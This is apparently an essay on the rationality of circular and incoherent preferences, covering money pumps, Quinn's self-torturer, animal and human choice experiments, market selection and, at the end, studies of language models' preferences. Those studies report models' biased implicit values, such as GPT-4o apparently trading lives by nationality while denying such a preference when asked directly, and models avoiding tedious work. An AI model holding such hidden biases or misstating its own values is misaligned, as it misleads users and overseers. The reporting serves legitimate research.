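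In Kiesewetter's view, being rational means responding correctly to the reasons available to you. Incoherent attitudes are faulty because they can't all be correct responses. If Hanna's reasons favour Crete over Lisbon and Lisbon over Norway, they presumably don't favour Norway over Crete, so at least one of her preferences goes against them. She should find out which one and change it. The circle shows that there is a mistake, but her reason for correcting it comes from facts about the trips.

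This is a good explanation when reasons settle each comparison, as they often do in medicine or engineering. For holidays, reasons may permit either preference in every pair, and then Hanna can have all three of her preferences without going against any reason. Reasons might also support preferences that form a cycle. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that this can happen because different considerations can matter in different comparisons. The heat might matter when Hanna compares Crete with Lisbon, the food when she compares Lisbon with Norway, and the crowds when she compares Norway with Crete.

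Alex Worsnip, by contrast, defends coherence as a distinct part of rationality. On his account, as Fink (2022) states it in *What (in)coherence is not*, attitudes are incoherent if and only if, necessarily, someone to whom they were fully transparent would be disposed to give up one of them. If Hanna read her three preferences on a card and changed one, the account would fit her well. But if she understood them and kept all three, then either something would be stopping her disposition from showing itself, or her preferences wouldn't be incoherent in Worsnip's sense. The people Grace calls "insistently incoherent" about the Allais paradox pose the same difficulty. Fink objects that the account can't assess every combination of attitudes, and that it implies someone can be incoherent just by having a single attitude.

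Worsnip's account supports the prediction that agents who see their incoherence clearly will tend to repair it, but this tendency does not itself give them a reason to do so. In his 2021 book *Fitting Things Together*, he argues that incoherence gives people reasons to treat the incoherent combination as off limits when they deliberate. Hanna would then have a reason to exclude the circular preferences when she thinks about what to prefer, but this would not give her a reason to choose one ranking over another.

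Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *Coherence as Competence*, doubts that any list of coherence requirements matches the cases that people find blatantly irrational. Her character Ace believes both a statement and its negation, but is in no position to know that he believes the negation. Another character, Di, has concluded after careful study that some contradictions are true, and believes one of them. Neither seems blatantly irrational. Broome exempts people like Di by allowing contradictory beliefs about a statement the believer considers special. Hanna could ask for a similar exemption if she had concluded after careful thought that preferences may be cyclic.

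Lasonen-Aarnio proposes instead that incoherent people usually manifest a bad disposition that leads to mistakes in a range of cases. She mostly sets preferences aside, but the idea extends to them easily. If Hanna has circular preferences because she focuses on a different feature when comparing each pair of trips, the same habit could mislead her when she chooses among three jobs or three treatments for an illness. This would be a reason to change the habit even if her taste in holidays did no harm, but the reason depends on the harm the habit might do her elsewhere.

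### The self-torturer

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man whose preferences form a circle but seem reasonable. The man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings differ so little that he can't feel the difference. Once a week he may turn the device up by one setting and collect $10,000. He can turn it back down only during a weekly trial period, when he can compare any settings he likes.

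At each setting he prefers the next, which feels the same and comes with another $10,000. By setting 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in such pain that he would gladly return the money to go back to 0. He therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but 0 to 1,000. He knows what lies ahead, and it is hard to say which preference someone who likes money and dislikes pain should give up. Quinn thought the man could keep them all, but that he should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it, even though he will want to go one step further when he gets there.

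Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy deny that every step is harmless. Suppose the man rates his pain out of 100 in many blind trials, and his ratings average 0 at the bottom setting and 95 at the top. The thousand steps raise the average by 95 points, so at least one of them raises it by at least 0.095 points, though he would never notice the difference in a single comparison. If he would pay more than $10 million to go from setting 1,000 back to 0, and all his pain can be priced on one scale, then at least one step adds pain priced at more than the $10,000 he gets for it. He should refuse that step, and his preferences are then no longer circular.

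A defender of Quinn can answer that two settings that feel the same are equally painful, even if the averages differ. Valuing all the pain on one scale also assumes that the man's preferences fit a ranking, which is the point in dispute. The first answer is less convincing than it looks, because the man can also compare neighbouring settings by comparing each with a third. Settings 500 and 501 may feel the same, but 501 may feel worse than 450 when 500 doesn't. He would then have evidence of a difference between 500 and 501 that he can't feel directly.

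Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman accept the man's preferences between neighbouring settings. He also has the vague aim of living without serious pain. No single step defeats this aim, but enough steps together will. On their view, he may take any particular step as long as he stops in time. Rationality constrains what he does over the whole series, and he can meet that constraint without changing how he ranks any two neighbouring settings.

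Quinn's example is a strong challenge to the view that circular preferences are always irrational, but it does little to defend Hanna's. It relies on many steps, each too small to feel, whereas Hanna can easily tell Crete from Lisbon.

### What these views imply for Grace's agent

Armendt and Broome would tell Grace's apple trader to settle on one price, which could be $1, $2 or $1.37. If asked why, Armendt would say that nothing more basic supports the norm of coherence, and Broome would say that he has no proof of it.

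Before changing its preferences, the trader could check whether both prices are for the same good, since an apple before lunch may be a different good from an apple after lunch. It could also check whether the conflict appears only over a long series of steps that each seem harmless, as in Quinn's example. In that case, it may need a plan for when to stop rather than new preferences. Neither suggestion applies if both prices are for the same apple at the same moment.

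Kolodny would say that the trader's incoherence gives it no reason to change in either direction. Grace's conclusion is similar, but her argument relies on explosion in the trader's own values, and Kolodny doesn't think reasons depend on an agent's values in this way. An apple still feeds someone and a dollar still buys part of a bus ticket, however confused the trader's preferences are. By looking at such facts, the trader may discover that $2 is too much to pay for an apple. Kiesewetter would give similar advice, and would add that having two prices is a sign that at least one is wrong.

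The trader can follow this advice only if facts about apples and dollars can give it reasons regardless of what it wants. Many philosophers, often citing David Hume, hold that all of an agent's reasons depend on its desires. If they are right and explosion holds for the trader's desires, the facts about what an apple can do give the trader no reason to prefer one price to the other, and Grace's question remains unanswered.

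## Whether evolution, markets and experience remove inconsistency

An apple trader with no reason to settle on one price can still go broke. If it keeps selling apples at $1 and buying them back at $2, it will run out of both apples and money, even though it thought every exchange was fair. A trader with a single price will still be in business. After a year, the market will have fewer traders with two prices, even though none of them has corrected its prices.

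This process is selection, and it avoids Grace's symmetry because it doesn't measure the loss by the agent's own values. The diner can weigh three better slices of pizza against the lost penny, but a landlord who evicts people for unpaid rent considers only the penny. Natural selection depends on the number of offspring, so a slice of pizza matters only as far as it feeds the diner, and onion does that about as well as mushroom.

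*Agency and Coherence*, a short essay on AI, describes how evolution could remove inconsistency from an imagined population of replicators, each with a random set of reflexes for turning one situation into another. Some replicators turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, and so get nowhere. A replicator that never doubles back is more likely to arrive somewhere. If arriving there helps it reproduce, its reflexes will spread.

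That condition matters because selection doesn't reward coherence for its own sake. Suppose one bakery prices its bread inconsistently and loses 1 per cent of its revenue to customers who notice. Another consistently sells every loaf for 5 per cent less than it costs to make. The consistent bakery will probably close first. Selection also has no effect on Hanna's circular taste in holidays, which never leaves her worse off.

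### When a circle costs less than its cure

Selection can remove only those faults that show up in situations the agent actually meets. Even then, avoiding the fault may take a better memory or slower decisions, which have costs of their own. If a circle comes up n times a year and costs c each time, and the machinery that would prevent it costs K a year to run, selection favours the machinery only when

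n × c > K

A hypothetical bird uses 150 kilojoules of energy a day. It has circular preferences among three feeding sites, so it wastes 3 kilojoules flying between them whenever all three are in season. A slightly larger memory would let it notice that it was back where it started, but would use an extra thousandth of its daily energy, or about 55 kilojoules a year.

| Times a year the circle comes up | Energy lost to the circle | Energy used by the larger memory | Which bird does better |
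|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 kJ | 55 kJ | the one with the circle |
| 18 | 54 kJ | 55 kJ | almost no difference |
| 100 | 300 kJ | 55 kJ | the one with the larger memory |

At four times a year, evolution would remove the larger memory and leave the circle. At 20 times a year, the larger memory saves about 5 kilojoules out of a yearly total of nearly 55,000, or roughly one part in ten thousand. If breeding success rises in the same proportion, a standard rule of thumb in genetics implies that chance will outweigh this advantage in any population with fewer than about 5,000 breeding birds.

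Unlike the diner and the purchasing program in the earlier sum, the bird doesn't have to mind its losses.

Coherence can also slow an agent down. A reader of *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that makes no mistakes and takes 1 unit of time per step with one that takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps. The faster agent wins any race in which it makes no mistake. The probability of this is 0.99ⁿ for a task of n steps, which stays above one half up to 68 steps. On longer tasks the slower agent usually wins.

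To explain why evolution hasn't made humans coherent, Grace argues that the strength of the pressure towards coherence depends on how difficult reform is, which depends on the mechanisms available for it. Other forces may also have favoured apparent incoherence, she says, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal and dishonesty is complicated. She warns against inferring too much from our slow progress, because well-designed computers already do things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

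### Bees, jays and a disappearing beetle

Some animals seem to have circular preferences. In 1994 the biologist Sharoni Shafir reported an experiment in which honeybees chose between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in how much nectar they held and how far the bee had to reach for it. Some of the bees had circular preferences, which Shafir took as evidence that bees compare flowers with one another instead of giving each a fixed value.

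Thomas Waite reported a similar result in 2001 for grey jays, which hoard food. He put raisins inside a tube, so a jay had to go further in to get more raisins. The options were one raisin at 28 centimetres, two at 42 and three at 56. The jays tended to choose one raisin over two, and two over three. If their preferences were consistent, they should have strongly favoured one raisin over three, but they didn't, and some preferred three.

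The biologists Alasdair Houston and John McNamara have argued, with various colleagues, that these animals' choices don't show that evolution has left them with inconsistent values. In a 2007 model, they showed that an animal can maximise its fitness and still violate transitivity, because its best choice depends on its state, such as how much energy it has stored. In a 2014 model, an animal that maximises its rate of food gain also violates transitivity, because an option it passes up may soon disappear, or a better one may soon return.

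Choices can form a circle when an option disappears. In an invented example, a bird finds two of the following foods at a time and wants to eat as much as it can before both are gone.

| Food | Units of food | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| beetle | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| crumbs | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| worm | 3 | 6 | 3 |

- Given the beetle and the crumbs, the bird eats the beetle first, because the crumbs will still be there four minutes later. If it began with the crumbs, the beetle would escape.
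- Given the crumbs and the worm, it eats the crumbs first, because it can finish them before the worm disappears. If it began with the worm, other birds would take the crumbs.
- Given the worm and the beetle, it can have only one, since whichever it leaves will be gone. It takes the worm, which is bigger.

The bird has one consistent aim, to eat more. If it could have only one item, it would rank them worm, beetle, crumbs, so a trader who offered to swap one item for another would make no profit from the bird. But an observer who records only the first bite will conclude that the bird prefers the beetle to the crumbs, the crumbs to the worm, and the worm to the beetle.

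Hunger can mislead an observer in the same way. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik reported in 2004 that starlings seemed to break a different rule of rational choice, but the effect went away when the experimenters kept the birds equally hungry in each condition.

These models prove only that a circle of choices can come from coherent preferences, so the jays' preferences may still have been incoherent. To find out, an experimenter would have to hold the jays' hunger constant and convince them that each choice was the last, which would be hard. For now, the animal experiments are weak evidence that selection leaves real inconsistency in place, and the calculation about rare circles is a better reason to expect some.

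### What people do after a money pump

Experimenters can make people lose through their own inconsistency and see how they respond. They have mostly used *preference reversal*, an inconsistency in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered the effect, and one of their transcripts records an interview with a student who showed it. Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise he lost 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and otherwise he lost 100. On average, the two bets were worth almost the same, about 385 points. He chose B all three times, but most recently priced A at 550 points and B at 400.

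Lichtenstein told him that the pattern was contradictory, but the contradiction didn't trouble him. She then led him through a money pump. She sold him A for 550 points, gave him B in exchange for A, and bought B back for 401, which left her 149 points ahead. He saw what was happening before she had finished, laughed at his own reasoning, and said he might change something.

But by the end of the interview he hadn't found anything to change. To escape the pump by changing only his price for A, he would have had to lower it below 400, and he thought the bet was worth more. He could have started choosing A, but he said he would be happier playing B.

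The student is a real example of Grace's diner. He accepted that losing points was bad, and never suggested that the loss was fine because he had liked each trade. But he couldn't tell from the loss which judgement was wrong, and he still believed all of them.

Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews experiments that used real money. In a 1990 experiment by Chu and Chu, 83 people considered three pairs of bets, one pair at a time, and stated which bet they preferred and a price for each. If someone's answers were inconsistent, the experimenters made the trades those answers implied, kept the profit, and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the answers agreed.

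People who were inconsistent on the first pair needed an average of only 1.7 rounds to become consistent. Since the procedure didn't let anyone move on while still inconsistent, people's first answers to each new pair are more informative. The table, calculated from Braga's numbers, separates people who had already lost money to the pump from people who hadn't.

| Pair of bets | Reversals among people who had never lost money | Reversals among people who had lost money |
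|---|---|---|
| First | 29 of 83 | (nobody yet) |
| Second | 11 of 54 | 5 of 29 |
| Third | 6 of 43 | 1 of 40 |

On the second pair, the two groups did about equally well. This suggests learning, because everyone in the right-hand column had been inconsistent on the first pair. On the third pair, only one person in 40 fell for the pump again. The numbers are small, but they all point towards greater consistency.

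In an earlier, gentler experiment from 1985, Berg and colleagues asked people about six pairs of bets, took money from them once for each inconsistency, and then repeated the questions. The average number of reversals per person fell from 2.42 to 1.60, and the average gap between the two prices in a reversal fell from $3.27 to $1.77. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of how much a trader could take from each person in one round, which fell from about $7.90 to $2.80. For people who repeated the task without a money pump, it fell from about $9.10 to $5.70. So practice helped by itself, losing money helped more, and people could benefit without becoming fully consistent.

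### Whether the lesson carries over

Braga has a serious doubt about Chu and Chu's experiment because its subjects had no chance of playing the bets, so their opinions of the bets didn't affect their earnings. They could escape the pump by stating any prices that agreed with their choices, even if they didn't believe those prices. Lichtenstein's student could have escaped in the same way by saying 399 without believing it.

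If people had only learned to give safe answers, we would expect them to go back to their old answers once the money pump stopped. *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) tested this by having people make similar choices in a setting without market discipline. The improvement carried over, even when the choices were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People had lowered the values they stated, and this ended their preference reversals.

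Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that money pumps mainly lowered the price people put on the riskier bet with the bigger prize, which is the change Lichtenstein's student thought would be wrong. They also describe a 2007 study by Cherry and Shogren in which people became more consistent after just hearing about hypothetical money pumps. Being pumped, really or hypothetically, also tended to lower the prices people put on other low-probability bets that weren't part of any pair.

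The result for the hypothetical pumps suggests that people will change their answers if they understand the loss, even if they don't suffer it. That is good evidence that they treat exploitability as a reason to change. It's less clear that their new answers are better. Someone who now puts a low price on every long shot may have corrected a mistake, or may have become suspicious of long shots in general.

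A study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, which Braga describes, offers an explanation for why people usually lowered the price. In the study, people also chose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Of the 620 reversals this method could diagnose, only 10 per cent involved circular choices. In about two thirds, the only fault was that people had priced the riskier bet higher than their own choices supported. They said it was worth more than the fixed sum, then took the sum instead. The psychologists proposed that people asked for a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the odds.

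So most people in these experiments had one weak judgement to give up, as in Byrnes's example of the plates. The experiments don't show what someone like the diner, whose three preferences are equally strong, would do. They also can't show what an agent that didn't care about losing money would do, because the participants evidently did care.

### Markets where nobody works the pump

Most people will never face a money pump like Chu and Chu's. Loomes and colleagues remark that transparent money pumps usually occur only in confidence tricks, and that people probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by having consistent preferences. They ran an experiment without a money pump to see how ordinary trading affects inconsistency.

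In an ordinary market, only some mistakes cost the trader money. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to its owner, who asks £5 for it. If the market price is £4, the owner misses a sale that would have gained them £1, and has a reason to ask for less next time. If the price is £2 or £6, asking £5 has the same result as asking £3, so the owner doesn't learn that £5 was too high.

The experiment had 175 participants, who traded in groups of five or seven. One bet offered a 19 per cent chance of £18 and the other an 81 per cent chance of £4. Each auction ran for six rounds, and afterwards everyone chose between the two bets. The table counts the people whose choice disagreed with their prices. In a typical reversal, someone chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

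| | Typical reversals | Opposite reversals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 | 53 |

Six rounds of trading didn't reduce the number of inconsistent people, but they did reduce another inconsistency, the tendency to demand more to sell a bet than one would pay to buy it. Market experience can evidently correct one inconsistency in a person without correcting another.

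An earlier experiment by Cox and Grether was more encouraging. Based on percentages that Braga reports, reversals in one of its auctions fell from 29 of 60 choices to 18 after five rounds. However, Loomes and colleagues point out that sellers in that experiment moved their asking prices towards the last market price. Someone who copies the market may look more consistent without having learned what the bet is worth to them.

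Inconsistency may also persist because it costs people little. The economist Glenn Harrison estimated that reversals in two of the laboratory experiments cost people an average of about 0.6 cents per decision, after allowing for the small chance that any one decision would count. Braga thinks this is too low. Harrison could observe only the gap between the two stated prices, and if the risky bet was worth even less than the price of the safe one, the expected loss could easily be four times as big, though still less than 3 cents. Braga also suspects that people don't notice the cost, in which case a larger one might not change their behavior either.

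Field evidence is more favourable to markets. In *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, List and Millimet (2005) gave more than 380 people aged 6 to 18 the kind of tests that economists apply to shoppers' purchases. Because people who choose to trade may be unusual, they introduced market experience themselves. *The Market: Catalyst for Rationality and Filter of Irrationality*, whose abstract is reproduced on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2009), used data from more than 800 people and found evidence that market experience makes preferences more consistent. This would be hard to reconcile with the results of Loomes and colleagues if all market experience had the same effect, but people may learn different things from six rounds in a laboratory than from repeated trading in the field.

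### Who keeps their money in a market

Even if traders never learn, the inconsistent ones might lose money until they have little effect on the market. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved the best-known result of this kind in 2006. They assumed that people can trade claims on every possible event, that total wealth stays within limits, and that all traders maximise expected utility and are equally patient. Under these conditions, anyone whose beliefs are less accurate than another trader's will eventually lose all their wealth.

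For example, suppose Petra and Quentin bet repeatedly on a fair coin. Petra's credence in heads is 0.5 and Quentin's is 0.6. Each divides their money between heads and tails in proportion to those credences, which is the best policy for someone who values each doubling of wealth equally. The ratio of Quentin's wealth to Petra's is multiplied by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 when the coin lands heads and by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 when it lands tails. After one of each, the ratio is 0.96 times what it was. If they start equally rich, then after 50 heads and 50 tails he has about 13 per cent as much as she does.

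But patience can outweigh accuracy. Suppose Petra spends 4 per cent of her wealth before each toss and Quentin only 1 per cent. One head and one tail now multiply his relative wealth by

0.96 × (0.99 ÷ 0.96)² ≈ 1.02

After the same 100 tosses he is nearly three times as rich as she is, although still wrong about the coin. Blume and Easley also showed that the result can fail when people can't trade claims on every event. Traders with mistaken beliefs may then survive, for instance because they are too optimistic about their investments and so save more.

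Quentin is coherent, since his credences in heads and tails add up to 1 and nobody can make a Dutch book against him. The market ruins him in the first case because he is wrong, although the theorem is often taken to show that markets weed out irrational traders. The theorem also assumes that every trader maximises expected utility, so it doesn't directly apply to traders with circular preferences. In a 1992 paper that did allow other ways of investing, Blume and Easley found that rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for an investment rule to survive. So markets do select traders by a fixed standard, the growth of their wealth, but coherence is only one of the things that affect it.

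### When exploiters compete

The most direct threat to an incoherent agent comes from other agents that look for incoherence to exploit. *Agency and Coherence* argues that once coherent agents exist, the pressure on everyone else to become coherent increases. In a lifeless environment, an incoherent agent encounters traps only by chance, but coherent agents will seek out incoherent ones and treat them as "pools of resources". The essay therefore predicts weaker pressure on a machine-learning model trained by itself.

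In the bird example, a hunter who profited from the circle would raise n, the number of times it comes up in a year. A circle that came up four times a year by chance might then come up a hundred times, which would make the larger memory worth having. The reader who compared fast and careful agents accepts that an exploiter would undermine the comparison, but adds that a coherent agent capable of exploiting others has to evolve first.

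The argument assumes that the exploiter has no competitors. Suppose one trader charges the diner a penny to swap through all the toppings and back to the first. A second trader offers the same swaps for half a penny, and a third for a quarter. If swapping slices costs the traders nothing, competition lowers the price until the diner can complete the cycle for free.

In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that in a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. This holds for almost any preferences about each period and any beliefs, however mistaken, about what she will do later. A monopolist, by contrast, could profit from someone who buys a gym membership every January and wants to get rid of it every February. The basic idea is that if everyone can trade at one consistent set of prices, each trade exchanges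 things of equal market value, so no chain of trades can lose value. Similarly, someone who buys and sells apples at a single price can't lose money.

The theorem assumes *time-separable* preferences, in which each period's consumption adds its own value to the total. The diner's preferences are circular within a single meal, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, although the falling price of swaps suggests a similar result.

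This protection also removes a reason to change. A diner who goes round the cycle for free has no loss to learn from and won't go broke doing it. *Safety in Markets* concludes that the absence of Dutch books doesn't by itself distinguish people with standard preferences from people without them. Competition could therefore leave a population full of agents whose incoherence never costs them money.

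The protection is weaker if trading has a cost. If each round takes a penny's worth of the trader's time, competition can't push the price below a penny, and the diner will still run out of money even if the traders make no profit. Yariv and Laibson's 2004 version of *Safety in Markets* finds that, with such costs, Dutch books are plausible only when people are wrong about their own future behaviour. For example, a gym member can avoid paying two sets of fees only if she knows in January what she will want in February.

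Competition can also discourage traders from looking for the diner's circle. If rivals can copy the discovery at once, the first trader never recovers the cost of the search. If the trader can keep it secret, the diner again faces a monopolist. Traders may undercut one another for the diner's custom, but competition gives no protection against exploiters who don't offer terms, such as pickpockets, who have no reason to take less when they have rivals.

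## Whether training makes AI systems more coherent

Developers can correct an AI system before anyone exploits it or it goes bankrupt. During training, software scores what the system does and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the system does more of what scored well. Like natural selection, training applies a fixed external standard, so the system needs no reason of its own to change.

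### What the reward tests

In reinforcement learning, the reward is a single number, so it can't rank outcomes in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Suppose developers train a purchasing program whose reward is the value of what it buys minus what it spends. Whenever the program pays for a series of trades that leaves it with the same goods it started with, its reward falls by the amount it paid, so training makes those trades less likely.

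However, training corrects only what affects the reward. If the program never has to choose among a violin, a canoe and a kite, it can have circular preferences about them forever. If circular preferences do reduce the reward, the program can stop the loss either by changing its preferences or by learning to refuse the last swap. Both changes give the same reward, so training doesn't favour either.

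Language models start with a different kind of training, in which they learn to predict a vast amount of writing by people who disagree with one another. At this stage, a model scores better by reproducing these disagreements than by resolving them.

### Raters who disagree in a circle

Developers often then ask people which of two answers is better. They fit a reward to these comparisons and train the model to earn it. But the comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose three raters rank three answers as follows.

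| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the same problem the councillors had, but without a budget. No assignment of rewards can match all three majorities, just as no set of scores could fit the diner's tastes.

A common way of fitting the reward r, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

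probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

With these votes, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. It predicts an even split on each pair, although the raters split two to one. If the majorities were unequal in size, the best fit could rank the answers, but the ranking would contradict at least one majority.

So the fitted reward is always consistent, even when the preferences it is fitted to are collectively inconsistent. In the symmetrical case, it turns circular preferences into a three-way tie, much as Grace supposes an incoherent agent's own values do. A model that earns the same reward for A, B and C has no incentive to prefer any of them, and this reward would not change any circular preferences it already had among them.

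### What larger models say they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on a set of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated the question with the order swapped. They then took outcomes in threes and calculated how likely the model's preferences were to be circular, as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This probability fell steeply as models grew, to below 1 per cent for the largest.

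A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns among three options are circles. So the largest models are far from random. But the result doesn't settle whether their underlying values are more consistent than those of small models. Suppose a model has a single ranking and answers against it with probability s, independently each time. Three of its answers will then form a circle with probability

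s²(1 − s) + s(1 − s)² = s(1 − s)

That is 9 per cent if it slips once in ten answers, and about 1 per cent if it slips once in a hundred. A smaller model could have an equally consistent ranking but express it less reliably.

Mazeika and colleagues also found other evidence of coherence. They fitted a utility function, which allowed for some randomness, to each model's preferences, and the fit was better for larger models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is well above chance if there were many options, but a good share of the choices still did not match the utility function.

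A utility function can also fit one set of answers while conflicting with another. The researchers inferred from comparisons of different numbers of lives in different countries that the model GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They say the same model may deny preferring one country's population to another's when asked directly. We could call the inferred exchange rate the model's implicit value, or treat the direct answer as its value and the exchange rate as a side effect. Grace's apple trader raised the same difficulty, because its choices implied, after long calculations, values that it would reject if asked.

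### Models that had to do the work they chose

Saying that a parrot would be nice costs a model nothing. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out what they chose. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, most of them from the website Quora, picked one and answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks and began work. (The researchers cut the work off early to save money, but the models didn't know that they would.)

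On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer circles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of circles. This agrees with what Mazeika and colleagues found, although the Quora experiment used different models, different options and choices that had a consequence.

Some of the circles, though, come from position bias rather than conflicting tastes. Many models favour whichever option appears first, or whichever appears second. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order, so a model that always took the first would in effect choose at random and produce circles a quarter of the time, even if it had no preference among the options themselves. When they removed the six models with the strongest position bias on the Quora questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and a version using only the models' rank order was no longer statistically significant. On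 the professional tasks, the same kind of filter left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues think the unfiltered numbers are more representative, because a model that chooses in circles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is right for anyone trading with the model, since a trader who knows that it picks the first option can put the one they want picked at the top of the list. But if the question is whether the model's values conflict, the filter should remove position bias. A user can cancel much of that bias by asking in both orders, whereas the diner's three tastes would still be circular in either order.

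Some of the preferences in the study are hard to trace to a reward. Models avoided long versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words into alphabetical order, more than long versions of creative ones. They also tended to avoid tasks from real estate. Developers have no obvious reason to train either preference, and the first works against the many customers who want tedious work done. If nobody rewarded these preferences, any consistency they have must come from something other than a direct penalty for circular preferences. The researchers couldn't test what the source was because they had no access to the models from before the later stages of training.

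When the options are simple, models already choose very consistently. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose among investments described only by their expected return and risk. The models almost never had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But moving an investment to a different place in the list could change the value a model put on it, and adding a third investment that was plainly worse could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These shifts rarely reversed a choice unless the options were nearly tied.

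Buchanan and Foster then trained one model towards a utility function they had chosen, with a set tolerance for risk, and the model's choices closely matched that function. This is good evidence that training can give a model a particular set of coherent preferences when the trainers reward them directly. The result doesn't show that training for another purpose, such as writing good software, would make a model's preferences about investments more coherent.

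### Better outcomes that win less often

A fixed set of outcomes isn't enough to show whether a model's preferences would extend sensibly to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 "ladders", each made up of seven versions of an outcome, ordered from worst to best. A ladder might begin with a very poor electricity generator and end with an excellent one. The researchers compared every rung with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each, and recorded how often the model preferred the rung.

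Suppose one of those other outcomes is a pet parrot. As the generator improves, a coherent model should choose it over the parrot at least as often as before. Win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent pass the test. If the fifth figure were 48 instead of 65, the series would fail, because the fifth generator would win less often than the fourth. *Strict monotonicity* is the share of such series that never fall. Each model has 3,000 series, one for each pairing of a ladder with another outcome.

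The table gives results for three sizes of GPT-5.4. With reasoning on, the model works through the question in writing before it answers.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the middle model did best both with and without it. Across model families, size and capability mattered even less. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that ranked last in capability of the 20 that Wang and colleagues tested, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning, slightly better than the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning, which tied for first in capability. Reasoning lowered the score of one other model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

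When the GPT-5.4 models compared two rungs of a ladder directly, they chose the better one at least 95 per cent of the time, so they hadn't misunderstood the ladders. A model could therefore prefer the fifth generator to the fourth and still be less willing to give up a parrot for the fifth than for the fourth.

The test is strict, because a series fails if the win rate falls at any one of six steps. If each step had an independent 9 per cent chance of a fall, only 57 per cent of series would pass, which is close to the standard model's score with reasoning. Many falls are also too small for a trader to exploit. If a generator's win rate drops from 50 to 48 per cent, the model is close to indifferent at both rates. A trader would need a cycle, such as the model choosing the fourth generator over the parrot, the parrot over the fifth generator, and the fifth generator over the fourth.

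In another respect the test is lenient, because a series that never changes also passes. A model that always picks the parrot, however good the generator, gets a perfect score. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, 80.1 per cent, but its average win rates were unusually flat, and it had the smallest share of series with a reliable trend. Preferring a parrot to any generator isn't incoherent, but such answers are poor evidence that the model responds consistently to improvements.

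Ajayi and colleagues also tested a version of GLM-4.5 that had been through only the first, text-predicting stage of training. It scored 10.1 per cent, against 79.5 for the finished model without reasoning. This gap may be due more to a difference in scoring than to the later stages of training making the model more coherent. The researchers counted the finished model's answers, but for the early version they used the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, which can show falls too slight to change any answer. Curves without reversals fitted the early version's results about as well as the finished model's (0.964 against 0.957, where 1 is a perfect fit).

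### One ranking or several

Most of this work treats a model's inconsistent answers as errors in applying a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such errors could explain the inconsistency. They had seven models compare every pair of items within each of four 50-item sets. The comparisons had right answers in two sets (which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life) but not in the other two (which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice when a car is out of control).

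Suppose a model has one ranking, with the same amount of noise on every item, and picks X over Y 70 per cent of the time and Y over Z 80 per cent of the time. It should then pick X over Z at least 80 per cent of the time, the higher of the two rates, because X and Z are further apart than either of the other pairs. The models broke this rule much more often than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task, and they still broke it when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

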